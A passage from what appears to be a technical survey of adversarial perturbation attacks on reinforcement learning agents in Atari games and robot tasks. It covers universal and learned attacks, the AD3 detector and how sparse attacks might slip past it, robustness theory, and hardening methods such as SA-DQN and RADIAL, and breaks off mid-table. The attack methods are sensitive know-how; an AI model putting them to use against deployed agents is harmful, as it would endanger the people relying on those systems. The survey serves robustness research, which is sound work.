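For each action, the researchers trained 100 masks from different random starts. They trained each mask against randomly weighted averages of the four substitutes' outputs, so that it would not depend too much on any one network. To test a mask on the victim, they took four consecutive recorded observations, added random masks to the first three and the mask being tested to the last, and checked whether the victim chose the intended action. For each action, they kept the mask with the highest success rate.

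The selected masks worked over 80 new episodes, though less well than masks computed from the victim's own weights. This is partial evidence that a prepared pattern can work on new images and a different network at the same time. However, the test covered only one game, the substitutes shared the victim's training algorithm, and selecting the masks still requires queries. Hussenot and colleagues call the results preliminary. They expect attacks that induce a chosen behaviour to transfer less easily than attacks that cause general disruption, because two DQNs from the same training program can react differently to the same image.

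Another experiment used photographs to test whether fixed masks work only on simple game screens. A mask computed from 80 photographs made VGG16, a large image classifier, label 88% of the remaining test photographs "tiger shark".

### One pattern for the whole game

CopyCAT has to switch masks as the target policy changes its mind. Tekgul and colleagues dropped the target policy and asked only for a low return, so they could use the same perturbation throughout the game. They tested three variants:

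- UAP-S contains a separate pattern for each of the four positions in the stack.
- UAP-O contains a single pattern and adds it to every observation.
- OSFW(U) averages gradients as Pan and colleagues did, but computes the perturbation from one recorded episode and uses it in all later ones.

The first two adapt universal adversarial perturbation, a method from image classification. The attacker copies the victim's weights, records one episode and keeps the network inputs in which the action probabilities vary more than average, a criterion related to the preference gap of Lin and colleagues. Starting from an empty pattern, the attacker goes through these inputs one by one. Whenever the current pattern doesn't change the agent's action, the attacker adds the smallest change that would, then trims the result to the budget. The search ends when the pattern changes the action in 95% of the recorded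 inputs, or after a fixed number of rounds.

The extra change comes from a procedure called DeepFool. If G is the gap between the values of two actions and w is the gradient of that gap, the step has the form

Δr = (|G| / ‖w‖₂²) · w,

taken in the direction that closes the gap. For the two-pixel classifier g(x) = 3x₁ − 2x₂ at (0.5, 0.5), the gap is 0.5 and ‖w‖₂² is 13. The step darkens the first pixel by 0.115 and brightens the second by 0.077, which brings g exactly to zero. A slightly longer step changes the answer. Because DeepFool looks for the shortest step, the finished patterns from UAP-S and UAP-O were fainter than FGSM perturbations with the same ε.

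UAP-S has a problem that Tekgul and colleagues don't discuss. They describe an agent that builds a new stack every four observations, so the attacker could add the four patterns in turn. In a standard DQN, the stacks overlap, so an observation's position changes at every decision and it would need a different pattern each time. The attacker would have to rewrite the stored image, which the read-only argument rules out. OSFW(U) also has a separate pattern for each position, so it has the same problem, which only UAP-O clearly avoids.

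They tested all three on DQN, PPO and A2C agents in Pong, Freeway and Breakout. The table gives the DQN's average return over ten episodes at ε = 0.01, or about two and a half grey levels:

| | Pong | Freeway |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 21.0 | 34.0 |
| FGSM, recomputed every time | −21.0 | 0.0 |
| One perturbation per episode | −20.0 | 2.0 |
| UAP-S | −21.0 | 2.1 |
| UAP-O | −19.8 | 4.0 |
| OSFW(U) | −21.0 | 0.5 |

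The attacks destroyed the agents' performance in Breakout too. The PPO agent in Freeway was the only exception among the nine combinations of agent and game. Random noise of the same size had no significant effect.

UAP-O, the variant with the fewest requirements, was almost as effective as the other attacks at this budget. The differences were clearer at smaller budgets, where FGSM did the most damage, UAP-S more than halved every agent's return from ε = 0.004 upwards, and UAP-O became effective at about 0.006.

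These results seem to contradict those from 2019, when the l-infinity masks had no effect in Space Invaders, but the games and methods differ. The 2019 mask came from a single step on the newest observation, while UAP-O searches repeatedly for inputs that its pattern does not yet affect. OSFW(U) also takes only one step, but it can use a separate pattern for each position in the stack. It is hard to say which difference matters most without a test of all these methods on the same agents.

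Fixed perturbations probably work better on Atari games than elsewhere. Tekgul and colleagues note that episodes of the same game are very similar, which helps a pattern made from averaged gradients. When they used OSFW(U) on photographs, it changed the classifier's prediction at most 30% of the time. The original universal perturbation method, which UAP-S follows, had reached 78%.

### Detecting an attack from the agent's actions

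A fixed perturbation may also evade a defence designed for changing perturbations. Tekgul and colleagues tested Visual Foresight, which predicts the current image from the previous three images and the agent's actions. If the predicted and received images lead to sufficiently different action values, the agent acts on the prediction. In Pong at ε = 0.01, this defence restored the full return of 21 against FGSM. The return was 0.7 against UAP-S and 0.4 against UAP-O, and it stayed at −21 against OSFW(U), possibly because the earlier images contain the same perturbation and pass it on to the prediction.

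Their own detector, the Action Distribution Divergence Detector (AD3), ignores the images and watches the agent's actions. An undisturbed agent has habits. After moving up, for instance, it may move up again 80% of the time. AD3 learns these frequencies from 12 clean episodes and uses another 24 to measure how much they normally vary. During a game, it computes the same frequencies for the current episode and measures their distance from the learned ones with the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

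D = Σ p · log(p / q),

where p and q are the two sets of probabilities. The distance is zero if they are identical. If the agent now repeats "up" only 50% of the time, it is about 0.2. AD3 raises an alarm when the distance exceeds a threshold by a set margin during a window of time.

In Pong, AD3 detected all five attacks on all three kinds of agent without a false alarm. In Freeway, it made no errors in 12 of the 15 combinations of agent and attack. In the other three, it missed some attacked episodes, up to half of them for one attack on the PPO agent. Some attacks in Freeway changed as few as 20% to 30% of the actions, which leaves fewer changes for AD3 to detect.

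AD3 performed worse on Breakout. For the DQN, three in ten alarms were false for four of the attacks. Against OSFW(U), only 20% of the alarms were correct, and AD3 found only 20% of the attacks. An attacked game can end after 112 steps, before the frequencies have settled. Tekgul and colleagues chose the detector's settings by searching for the best scores on these games, and each score comes from ten episodes, so AD3 could perform worse on a new game.

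Tekgul and colleagues claim in their abstract that AD3 detects "all known adversarial perturbations", but they tested it on five attacks, all of which act throughout the episode. They acknowledge that an attacker who knows about AD3 could act less often, but reply that this would weaken the attack. That reply is less reassuring given the timing experiments, in which Sun and colleagues needed to alter only two or three steps in Pong and Breakout. A few unusual actions would hardly change the frequencies over a whole episode.

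An alarm can also come late. In Pong, AD3 skips the first 400 steps and then uses a window of 200, which together take 40 seconds at 15 decisions per second. Tekgul and colleagues suggest suspending the game when the alarm sounds, and they count a suspended game as not lost. This works for Pong but, as Hussenot and colleagues observe, other agents may have to keep acting even after they detect an attack.

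### A network that generates the perturbations

An attacker who wants a different perturbation for each frame can do most of the computation during training. In *PGN*, Li, Li and colleagues (2023) trained a network to generate such perturbations against DQNs in Pong, Ms. Pac-Man, Space Invaders and Qbert. Training penalises the network for large perturbations and for failing to change the victim's Q-values as intended. Like the network by He and colleagues, it generates each perturbation during play without searching for one.

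One version of the attack tries to move the agent away from its best action, and another tries to move it towards its worst. For the second, the training program sets the worst action's value to ten times the highest Q-value, keeps the other actions in the same order, and trains the generator to produce images that lead to this ranking. The first version did well in Pong but was weak in the other games. The second was more effective, which fits Pattanaik and colleagues' argument that an attacker should aim for the worst action.

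Li and colleagues also propose measuring stealth by the share of actions that stay the same under attack, reasoning that an onlooker sees the agent's moves but not its inputs. The highest share they highlight for the second version is 33%, in Space Invaders, nearly 20 percentage points above the other methods. Even there, the agent made a different move about two times out of three, which an onlooker or a detector like AD3 might well notice.

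The generator addresses the time limit but not the other objection, because it needs the current observation and the attacker needs a way to alter the image after seeing it.

### How close a fixed perturbation comes to a patch

Like a printed patch, UAP-O is prepared in advance and stays the same whatever happens in the game. Once it is in place, the attacker does not need to watch the game or choose when to attack. In the experiments, about two minutes were enough to compute the perturbation for a DQN in Pong.

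CopyCAT resembles a fixed perturbation only in that its masks are computed in advance. The attacker still has to watch the game, run the target policy and apply the right mask at each decision, 15 times a second. A printed pattern cannot switch between the six masks.

Both attacks also make faint changes across the whole image, whereas a patch replaces the pixels in one region. Reproducing UAP-O outside the computer would require something like a film over the entire screen, exactly aligned with the picture, that brightens some points by two grey levels and darkens others. Tekgul and colleagues added their patterns after preprocessing had shrunk the image and turned it grey. CopyCAT's masks had 84 by 84 values too, so they were also added after this step. The read-only attacker stays out of the agent's memory but still edits the agent's processed images.

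The 2019 masks look more like patches. Hussenot and colleagues penalized the masks' size but set no limit on it, and one mask for Space Invaders changed some pixels by as much as 75 grey levels while staying close to zero almost everywhere else. Its l2 norm was 353 grey levels, about the same as changing 22 pixels by 75 each. They believed that a person could play just as well with the masks on the screen, but did not test this with players. The masks still differ from physical patches because they add to the picture underneath and the attacker had to switch between them.

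## Theory of the strongest observation attacker and tests on hardened agents

Most attackers described so far follow a rule of thumb, such as lowering the probability of the agent's preferred action. A successful attack shows that the agent can fail, but an attack may be unsuccessful either because the agent is robust or because the rule is poor. To tell which, researchers need to know how far the best possible attacker could lower the agent's return within a given budget.

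### The state-adversarial decision process

*Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations* (2020) puts this question in mathematical form. It starts from the Markov decision process, the standard description of a game in reinforcement learning, which consists of the states, the actions, the rewards and the probabilities of moving from one state to another. In this model, what happens next depends only on the current state and action. The state-adversarial version adds an attacker who, in state s, shows the agent another input ŝ from an allowed set N(s), for example all inputs that differ from the true one by at most ε per pixel. The game continues from the true state, since changing the pixels in a picture of Pong does not move the ball.

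If the victim never changes, the value of a state under the strongest attacker obeys

V(s) = min Σ π(a | ŝ) · E[r + γ · V(s′)],

where the minimum runs over all inputs ŝ in N(s) and the sum over all actions a. Here π(a | ŝ) is the probability that the victim takes action a when it sees ŝ, while the reward r and the next state s′ depend on the true state. A DQN always takes its highest-valued action, so for a DQN the sum has a single term. The ordinary Bellman equation takes a maximum over the agent's actions, and this one takes a minimum over the attacker's images.

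Suppose a game alternates between two states, A and B, starting in A. The right action is "up" in A and "down" in B, and it earns 1 point in either state. A wrong action in B only forfeits the point, but a wrong action in A ends the game. The discount factor is 0.9. The agent plays perfectly when it sees the true state, but the attacker can make either state look like the other.

| The attacker deceives the agent | Wrong actions | Rewards | Value from A |
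|---|---|---|---|
| Never | None | 1, 1, 1, 1, … | 1 / (1 − 0.9) = 10 |
| At every B | Every second move, without end | 1, 0, 1, 0, … | 1 / (1 − 0.81) = 5.26 |
| At A | One | 0, and the game is over | 0 |

An attacker that tries only to cause as many wrong actions as possible would deceive the agent at every B, but the agent would still keep more than half its value. The strongest attacker does more damage with a single wrong action.

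Applying the equation repeatedly finds this attack. The calculation starts with the unattacked value of 10 for both states. In A, the attacker can let the agent play correctly, which gives 1 + 0.9 × 10 = 10, or deceive it, which gives 0, so V(A) becomes 0. In B, the options are 10 and 0 + 0.9 × 10 = 9, so V(B) becomes 9. The next round uses the new value of A, which lowers V(B) to 0, and the values then stop changing. The 2020 paper proves that each round multiplies the largest remaining error by at most γ, so the calculation always converges to the same answer. This calculation is feasible for two states but not for the screens of an Atari game.

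The undisturbed agent's Q-values would have been enough to find the weak spot here. A wrong action lowers the return by 10 in A and only 1 in B, so an attacker who times the attack by the difference between Q-values would also strike at A. Q-values become misleading when the damage takes two steps. At a fork, for example, the road might have a Q-value of 10, a cliff path 9.9 and a muddy track 8. An attacker who aims for the lowest Q-value sends the agent down the track, which lowers its return by 2. The cliff path has a high value only because a Q-value assumes good play from the next step on. An attacker who can strike again at the next step can send the agent along the cliff path and then over the edge.

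### The attacker's own game

Finding the best attack is itself a decision problem. The attacker's game has the same states as the original, but each move is a choice of which allowed input to show the victim, and the reward is the victim's reward with its sign reversed. The victim reacts to every input in a fixed way, so it becomes part of the environment, like the opponent's paddle in Pong. Standard theory then guarantees that a best attacker exists and never needs to act at random. Because the attack is itself a game, any algorithm that can learn to play a game can try to learn it.

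This holds only if the victim stays the same and reacts only to its current input. A DQN meets these conditions as long as the state includes its whole stack of observations. If the attacker can alter only the newest observation, the state must also include the earlier perturbations still in the stack.

### Why the victim may have no best strategy

Finding the best defence is harder. In the game with A and B, an agent that always plays "up" ignores the images, so it earns 5.26 starting from A under any attack. No agent that decides from the current image alone can guarantee more. A and B alternate, so an agent with memory can count its steps to know which one it is in and earn the full 10, almost 5 points more.

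A stationary Markov policy is a rule for choosing actions that depends only on the current input and never changes over time. Without an attacker, a finite game with discounted rewards always has such a policy that is best in every state. The 2020 paper gives a game in which this is no longer true under attack. The game has three states and two actions, "stay" and "move on", and moving on leads from state 1 to 2, from 2 to 3 and from 3 back to 1. The agent earns 1 for moving on in state 1 and for staying in state 2 or 3, and nothing otherwise. The discount factor is 0.99, and the attacker can make any state look like any other.

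| Policy | Value in state 1 | In state 2 | In state 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right action everywhere, no attacker | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Right action everywhere, attacked | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Always stay, attacked | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| Always move on, attacked | 33.7 | 33.0 | 33.3 |
| Toss a coin, attacked | 50 | 50 | 50 |

No policy is best in all three states. A policy that was would have to be worth 100 in states 2 and 3, because always staying achieves that. It would therefore have to stay whenever it is shown state 2 or 3, and also whenever it is shown state 1, since otherwise the attacker would show it state 1 while it is in state 2 or 3. But then it is worth 0 in state 1, where tossing a coin is worth 50.

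The result concerns only policies that are best in every state at once, so a designer who knows where the game starts can still look for the policy with the highest guaranteed value from there. The example also shows that randomness can help, but a DQN cannot use it because it always takes the action it rates highest.

*Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2021) demonstrates the value of memory on a small grid with a target and several traps. The agent used a table of exact values instead of a neural network, and the attacker could make its position look like a neighbouring cell. The attacker repeatedly led the agent into a trap, which shows that an agent can be vulnerable even if its network has no flaws. A planning program then computed a controller with eight memory states that almost eliminated the effect of the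 attack.

In Atari games the main weakness is probably the network, as Zhang and colleagues also suspect. The attacks in the three-state game and on the grid make one true state look exactly like another. A change of one grey level can't do that to a picture of Pong, because the ball is still plainly visible where it was. Most methods for hardening DQNs try to fix the network.

### A learned attacker with a goal of its own

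Tretschk, Oh and Fritz (2018), in *Sequential Attacks on Agents for Long-Term Adversarial Goals*, had already trained an attacker by treating the victim as part of the game. They gave the attacker a point whenever the ball in Pong hit the middle fifth of the opponent's side, whether or not the opponent returned it, so the attacker's reward was not simply the reverse of the victim's.

Their attacker is a neural network that takes the victim's input and produces a perturbation. They joined it to a trained DQN, froze the DQN's weights and trained the pair as if it were a single DQN with the new reward. Training requires the victim's weights because the gradient must pass through the victim. During play, the attack requires only one pass through the attacker network per decision.

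The victims were eight DQNs, three from OpenAI's collection of trained agents and five that Tretschk and colleagues trained themselves. Without an attack, each hit the middle about 100 times in 40,000 frames while trying to win. Under attack, they hit it about as often as new DQNs trained from scratch to do so. The perturbations had an l2 limit of 2.8, which is about four grey levels per input value if spread evenly. Changes of this size are visible, but the researchers judged that they would not disturb a human player. Higher limits gave less consistent results, perhaps because training became unstable.

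For comparison, Tretschk and colleagues let a DQN trained for the new reward choose each action and used FGSM to push the victim towards it. In their own agents, this induced the chosen action 86% to 95% of the time and did about as well as the learned attacker. In OpenAI's agents, it worked only 49% to 61% of the time and earned far fewer points, while the learned attacker still succeeded. They suggest that OpenAI's agents were harder for FGSM to fool because OpenAI had trained them for 200 million frames instead of 80 million and with fewer random moves late in training.

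CopyCAT controlled about 85% of actions but still failed to match Rainbow's return, so the share of actions an attacker must control evidently depends on the game and the goal.

### SA-RL and PA-AD

Zhang and colleagues trained an attacking network using the negative of the victim's reward, a method now known as SA-RL. The network outputs a change for every number in the observation, and the program limits these changes to the allowed size. The attacker doesn't need the victim's weights or gradients because it learns from what the victim does.

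Zhang and colleagues tested SA-RL on simulated robots, whose observations have between 11 and 111 numbers. In Ant, a four-legged robot, a PPO agent normally scored 5,687. The strongest earlier attack cut this to 268, and the robot more or less stopped. SA-RL cut it to −872 by making the robot run the wrong way. Zhang and colleagues call this attacker "optimal" in quotation marks because a neural network only approximates the best attack possible in theory.

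For an Atari game, SA-RL has to choose 28,224 numbers at every decision. In *Who Is the Strongest Enemy?*, Sun, Zheng and colleagues (2021) made this problem smaller by dividing the work. (This is not the group behind the critical point attack.) In their method, PA-AD, a "director" learns which action the victim should take next, and an "actor", which needs the victim's weights, searches for the perturbation that gives this action the largest lead over all others. Against a DQN in Pong, the director chooses among only six actions. Because the director learns from the victim's reversed reward, it can choose a move that looks harmless now but leads to heavy losses later.

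Against agents that sample their actions, the director chooses a direction in which to shift the action probabilities, and the actor shifts them as far in that direction as the budget allows. Sun and colleagues prove that some best attack always shifts the probabilities this far, so splitting the attack between director and actor does not weaken it in theory. In practice, the guarantee depends on a director that has learned perfectly and an actor that always finds the best perturbation.

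They attacked DQNs in seven Atari games with a limit on the l-infinity norm and averaged the returns over 1,000 episodes:

| Game | ε | No attack | Away from the best action | Towards the lowest Q-value | SA-RL | PA-AD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boxing | 0.001 | 96 | 53 | 88 | 94 | 19 |
| Pong | 0.0002 | 21 | −10 | 14 | 20 | −21 |
| RoadRunner | 0.0005 | 46,278 | 17,012 | 5,765 | 43,615 | 0 |
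| Freeway | 0.0003 | 34 | 12 | 15 | 34 | 9 |
| Seaquest | 0.0005 | 10,650 | 3,820 | 6,468 | 8,152 | 2,304 |
| Alien | 0.00075 | 1,623 | 819 | 938 | 1,693 | 256 |
| Tutankham | 0.00075 | 227 | 30 | 88 | 202 | 0 |

PA-AD did the most damage in every game. In Pong it made the agent lose every point with changes of a twentieth of a grey level. Its lead was small in Freeway and nearly vanished in Seaquest, where Korkmaz's 2020 improvement of the attack that pushes the agent away from its best action cut the agent's score to 2,337. SA-RL did no more damage than random noise in most games. It had the same number of training steps as PA-AD, so the result shows that it learns too slowly on images, but it might still succeed with more training.

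Pattanaik and colleagues argued for pushing the agent toward the action with the lowest Q-value, but in this table that attack was weaker than the original one in six of the seven games. With such small perturbation budgets, the attack probably often fails to make the agent choose the worst action, and then the agent keeps its preferred action and loses nothing. PA-AD's director can learn which actions are both achievable and worth causing.

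All these budgets are too small to store in an 8-bit image, so the scores apply to an attacker who edits numbers inside the agent's software. The scores are still useful for testing a defence. Before 2021, someone who tried only the attack towards the lowest Q-value at ε = 0.0002 might have concluded that the Pong agent was fairly robust, since it still won by 14 points.

### Training on attacked images

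The obvious way to harden an agent is to attack it while it learns. In *Whatever Does Not Kill Deep Reinforcement Learning, Makes It Stronger*, Behzadan and Munir (2017) did this with DQNs playing Breakout and Pong. Once an agent was close to its best score, they altered each observation with a fixed probability, using FGSM with a limit of 0.004, or one grey level.

When the attack probability was 0.2 or 0.4, the return fell and then recovered. At 0.8 and 1, it did not recover before the experiment ended. The recovered agents played almost as well as the originals on clean images and better than them when FGSM altered every frame. Behzadan and Munir suggest that recovery starts once the agent has stored enough attacked observations to learn from. That would explain the delay, but not why the agents attacked more often failed to recover, since they collect such observations faster.

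They also compared two ways of exploring during training. Agents that chose some moves at random lost less of their return than agents that added noise to their weights, but the agents with noisy weights started to recover sooner.

The test used the same attack, at the same strength, as the training. The 2020 paper on the state-adversarial process repeated the idea with its own DQNs, attacking half of all frames during training, and then used a stronger test, ten steps of PGD at ε = 1/255. The first row of this table gives the results, with the score before the arrow on clean images and the score after it under attack:

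| Training method | Pong | Freeway | BankHeist | RoadRunner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks on half the frames | 10.1 → −21 | 25.4 → 0 | 1,126 → 9 | 22,944 → 14 |
| Imitation with bounds | 19.7 → 18.1 | 32.9 → 32.5 | 239 → 191 | 12,107 → 5,753 |
| SA-DQN with search | 21 → 21 | 33.9 → 23.7 | 1,245 → 1,006 | 34,032 → 20,402 |
| SA-DQN with bounds | 21 → 21 | 30.0 → 30.0 | 1,235 → 1,232 | 44,638 → 44,732 |

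Training on attacked frames made the agents worse on clean images and hardly helped under attack. The second row comes from *Online Robustness Training for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, which trains a second network to copy a DQN's choices and to keep making the same choices under perturbation. Those agents faced only four steps of PGD, so their scores may slightly overstate their robustness. They kept most of their return in three games, but in BankHeist and RoadRunner their return was low even without an attack.

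### Keeping the top action in place

SA-DQN, the method in the last two rows, grew out of a theorem about how much an attacker can take. For any fixed policy,

largest loss of value ≤ α · D, with α = 2 · (1 + γ / (1 − γ)²) · (largest possible reward),

where D measures how much an allowed perturbation can change the policy's action probabilities, from 0 for no change to 1 for a complete change. If perturbations barely change what the agent does, they cannot cost it much.

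The bound is extremely loose. With γ = 0.99 and rewards of at most 1, α is 19,802, although no state can be worth more than 100. For a DQN, D is 0 if the top action never changes and 1 if it changes even once. The theorem therefore promises something useful only when no allowed perturbation changes any action, and SA-DQN tries to bring the network as close to that as possible. It adds this penalty to the normal training loss for each input s:

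max( largest value of [Q(ŝ, a) − Q(ŝ, a*)], −c )

Here a* is the action the agent prefers on the clean input, and the maximum is over all allowed inputs ŝ and all other actions a. The penalty is positive if some perturbation can give another action a higher value than a*. It stops falling once the value of a* exceeds that of every other action by at least the small margin c on all allowed inputs.

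The training program can search for the largest value with PGD, which may miss the worst perturbation, or compute a bound that no perturbation can exceed. For the two-pixel classifier g(x) = 3x₁ − 2x₂ at (0.5, 0.5), changing each pixel by up to 0.05 shifts g by at most 0.05 × (3 + 2) = 0.25. So g stays between 0.25 and 0.75, and no attack of that size can change the answer from "seven". With changes of up to 0.15, g ranges from −0.25 to 1.25, and its negative values give the answer "three". For a deep network, the program computes such ranges layer by layer, and they become wider than the range of values an attack can actually produce. If the ranges for two actions do not overlap, no attack of that size can change which action ranks higher, but an overlap does not prove that such an attack exists.

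Training with bounds gave the better results under attack. It lowered the Freeway score by four points even without an attack, but in BankHeist and RoadRunner the attack hardly changed the scores, and 50 steps of PGD did no more harm than ten. In Pong, the bounds guaranteed the agent's action at every step of the test episodes, so no attacker with a budget of one grey level could have changed any of its moves. In RoadRunner, they guaranteed only 47.5% of the actions, so the high score there shows only that PGD failed to find an effective attack.

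### RADIAL and the overlap between actions

Oikarinen, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning through Adversarial Loss*, argued that some changes of action do not matter. If two actions are almost equally good, a perturbation that swaps them costs nothing, and training should not waste effort on preventing it. Their method, RADIAL, combines the normal loss with an adversarial one,

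L = κ · L(normal) + (1 − κ) · L(adversarial),

where κ, a number between 0 and 1, sets the balance. For a DQN that takes action a, the adversarial loss adds up a product for every other action y:

L(adversarial) = Σ (Q(a) − Q(y)) · overlap(y)

Any action better than action a counts as zero. The overlap is the highest value that action y could reach under perturbation minus the lowest value that action a could fall to, plus a safety margin of half the normal difference between them. A negative result also counts as zero.

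The Breakout agent's values are 4.10 for left, 4.07 for right and 3.50 for staying put. If it goes left and perturbations can shift every value by up to 0.40, the value for left could fall to 3.70.

| Other action | Value lost | Overlap | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 0.03 | 4.47 − 3.70 + 0.015 = 0.785 | 0.02 |
| Stay | 0.60 | 3.90 − 3.70 + 0.30 = 0.50 | 0.30 |

The action "right" overlaps more with "left" than staying put does, but staying put adds over ten times as much to the loss because it would do real harm. Training therefore focuses on preventing the agent from staying put.

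Oikarinen and colleagues trained their agents for a budget of one grey level, as in SA-DQN, and then tested both kinds with ten steps of PGD at up to five. Each score is an average over 20 games:

| Game | Agent | No attack | 1 level | 3 levels | 5 levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BankHeist | Plain DQN | 1,326 | 30 | 0 | 0 |
| | SA-DQN | 1,238 | 1,237 | 1,213 | 1,130 |
| | RADIAL | 1,350 | 1,350 | 1,348 | 1,183 |
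| Freeway | Plain DQN | 33.9 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| | SA-DQN | 30.0 | 30.0 | 30.1 | 27.7 |
| | RADIAL | 33.2 | 33.4 | 33.4 | 29.1 |
| Pong | Plain DQN | 21 | −21 | −21 | −20.9 |
| | SA-DQN | 21 | 21 | 21 | −19.8 |
| | RADIAL | 21 | 21 | 21 | 21 |
| RoadRunner | Plain DQN | 43,390 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| | SA-DQN | 45,870 | 44,300 | 20,170 | 3,350 |
| | RADIAL | 44,495 | 44,445 | 39,560 | 23,820 |

RADIAL matched or beat SA-DQN under every attack and lost almost no score on clean images. It took 17 hours to train, compared with 35 for SA-DQN. Protection can end suddenly as attacks get stronger. In Pong, the SA-DQN agent won every point when attacks changed pixels by up to three grey levels, but lost nearly every point at five.

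These four games may be unusually favourable. Oikarinen and colleagues think earlier researchers probably chose them because they are easy for Q-learning. They also hardened PPO agents with larger networks on ProcGen, a set of newer games with randomly generated levels, and found that hardening reduced scores without an attack more clearly there. In Jumper, the hardened agent scored 6.6 on clean training levels, compared with 8.7 for a plain agent. Under an attack of five grey levels, the plain agent fell to 3.4 and the hardened one scored 6.8. The protection carried over to new game levels, where the hardened agent scored 3.9 without an attack and 3.6 with one.

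The same experiments add to the doubt about whether DQNs are especially fragile. With changes of one grey level, a plain A3C agent kept 1,103 of 1,109 points in BankHeist and all 21 in Pong, where plain DQNs lost everything. But the A3C network also had layers that pass on only the largest of several neighbouring values and so absorb many small changes. Oikarinen and colleagues attribute the difference partly to these layers and partly to A3C's more random training.

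### How hard the tests were

PGD searches for a perturbation that changes the agent's action, whether or not the new action is worse. In Freeway, stronger attacks sometimes raised the score, which Oikarinen and colleagues took as a sign that PGD is a weak test. They proposed a second measure, the greedy worst-case reward. To compute it, the program uses the bounds at every step to list all actions that a perturbation might cause, then makes the agent take the one with the lowest Q-value.

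This measure can make an agent look worse than it is, because the bounds may include actions that no real perturbation could cause. It can also make the agent look better than it is, because choosing actions greedily, one step at a time, can miss a sequence that does more harm overall. In short stretches of Freeway, where the researchers could check every sequence of possible actions, the greedy result was correct at three budgets and too optimistic in 3 of 40 episodes at two others.

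At one grey level in RoadRunner, RADIAL scored 45,770 on this measure and SA-DQN scored 0, although SA-DQN scored 44,300 under PGD. Either SA-DQN's bounds were too loose or a better attacker would have made it fail, and the scores are not enough to tell which. The same doubt applies to the plain A3C agent's good result in Pong, because its greedy worst case was −21.

The table shows how a better attacker can affect the returns of hardened agents in Ant, a robot task, with a budget of 0.15. SA-PPO is the counterpart of SA-DQN for PPO agents. ATLA, from Zhang and colleagues, alternates between training an agent and training an SA-RL attacker. The version here uses a network with memory and adds a penalty for sensitivity to perturbation. PA-ATLA does the same with PA-AD as the attacker.

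| Hardened agent | No attack | Strongest attack of 2020 | SA-RL | PA-AD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SA-PPO | 4,292 | 3,412 | 2,511 | −1,296 |
| ATLA | 5,359 | 4,136 | 3,765 | 220 |
| PA-ATLA | 5,469 | 4,124 | 3,694 | 2,986 |

Two of the three agents appeared well protected until Sun and colleagues built PA-AD, an attacker that the agents' designers did not have. PA-ATLA did best against PA-AD, but it had trained against it, so its score is weak evidence of how it would do against a new attacker. Sun and colleagues report that PA-ATLA also makes Atari agents more robust, at budgets of up to three grey levels.

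Only a guarantee avoids this race, and guarantees have been easiest to obtain in simple games. Guaranteeing individual actions also does not guarantee the score. If even one action is uncertain, the game may follow a path that the test did not cover, and the number of possible paths grows exponentially with the length of the game.

### Changes that are large but ordinary

SA-DQN and RADIAL use a norm to define a small change, and later work has kept this definition. *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning through Bootstrapped Opportunistic Curriculum* (2022), for example, builds on RADIAL's overlap loss and calls an agent robust if attacks up to a given size do not significantly reduce its return.

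*Adversarial Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Requires Redefining Robustness* (2023) challenges the definition of robustness. The experiments changed the brightness and contrast of the game images, rotated them and added compression artefacts. None of these changes depends on the victim's weights. Agents with ordinary training were more robust to them than agents hardened with SA-DQN or RADIAL.

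The hardened agents predictably had no guarantee here, because they had trained for changes of only one grey level per pixel. Brightening a picture by a tenth of the full range moves most pixels by about 25 levels, and rotating it slightly can turn a pixel at the edge of the ball from white to black. Neither change would bother a person much, but both are very large when measured by the largest change to any pixel.

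Hardened agents did worse than plain ones, which is a more serious objection because it suggests that the training trades one weakness for another. A network trained to ignore faint changes everywhere may have to rely more on a few strong features, such as the overall contrast between an object and its background, and so perform poorly when those change. The comparison does not establish this explanation. The gains against faint perturbations also remain, so an operator concerned only about an attacker inside the software may still prefer the hardened agent.

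Oikarinen and colleagues had themselves warned that terms such as "certified defense" can sound very convincing to people who do not know how narrow the protection is. They listed changes in contrast and brightness as future work because these happen all the time in images from cameras on cars or robots. A patch also far exceeds the perturbation budgets in these experiments.

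## How a physical patch attacker differs from an attacker who edits pixels

Most of the attackers described so far edited pixel values directly. An attacker who sticks a printed pattern on the screen, or puts one in front of a robot's camera, has much less control over what the network receives but can change the covered pixels far more.

| | Attacker who edits pixels | Attacker with a physical patch |
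|---|---|---|
| Access | Writes to the image data while the agent plays | Reaches the scene or the screen once |
| Region | Any number in the observation or the network input | One small area in view |
| Size of change | Usually faint, with a limit set by a norm | Anything the printer or display can show, with a limit on the area |
| Timing | Can start, stop or switch at every decision | In place before the agent looks, and stays there |
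| Visibility | Often invisible to a person | Visible to anyone who looks |
| Dependence on the current frame | May compute a new perturbation for each frame | None |
| What passes through the camera | None of the perturbation, which comes in later | The whole pattern |

The left column describes the least restricted form of pixel editing. This setting is still common in Atari experiments, and He and colleagues used it on six games in 2026. Other attackers fall between the two columns. For example, the read-only attacker edits only the newest observation, and UAP-O adds the same faint pattern to every frame.

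### Access, timing and visibility

To edit pixels, an attacker has to get into the agent's software or into the connection that carries its images. A patch only requires access to whatever the agent is looking at. In *Hidden in Plain Sight* (2026), a study of robots that follow instructions in ordinary language, the attacker may place one patch in the robot's view but can't change the robot's weights, training data, state or instruction. The study considers one attacker who still has the victim's gradients and another who can only submit images and instructions and see which actions come back.

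A printed patch stays in view between frames, so rules for timing the attack don't help the attacker. A pattern on a display could change during the game, but the attacker would have to watch the game and respond in time. *Physical Atari* (Javed, Modayil and colleagues, 2026) describes a robot built to study learning rather than attacks, which watches an Atari game through a camera and moves a real joystick. The time from a picture on the screen to the finished joystick movement was about 165 milliseconds, or two and a half decisions at the usual 15 per second. An attacker who filmed the game and responded with new patterns would face at least part of that delay.

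A patch is visible, but people may not recognise it as an attack. Brown and colleagues disguised one of their patches as a tie-dye peace sign, and it kept much of its ability to fool the classifier. Such a sticker would be less noticeable on a wall than on the screen in a game of Pong.

### The budget of an 8 by 8 patch

Suppose a patch covers 8 by 8 pixels of the 84 by 84 observation and changes each of them by 0.5, half the range from black to white. After four decisions it is in all four stacked observations and affects 8 × 8 × 4 = 256 of the 28,224 inputs, or 0.9%. The matching rule of Huang and colleagues converts this change into an equivalent ε for each norm:

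| Norm | Size of the change | Equivalent ε | In grey levels |
|---|---|---|---|
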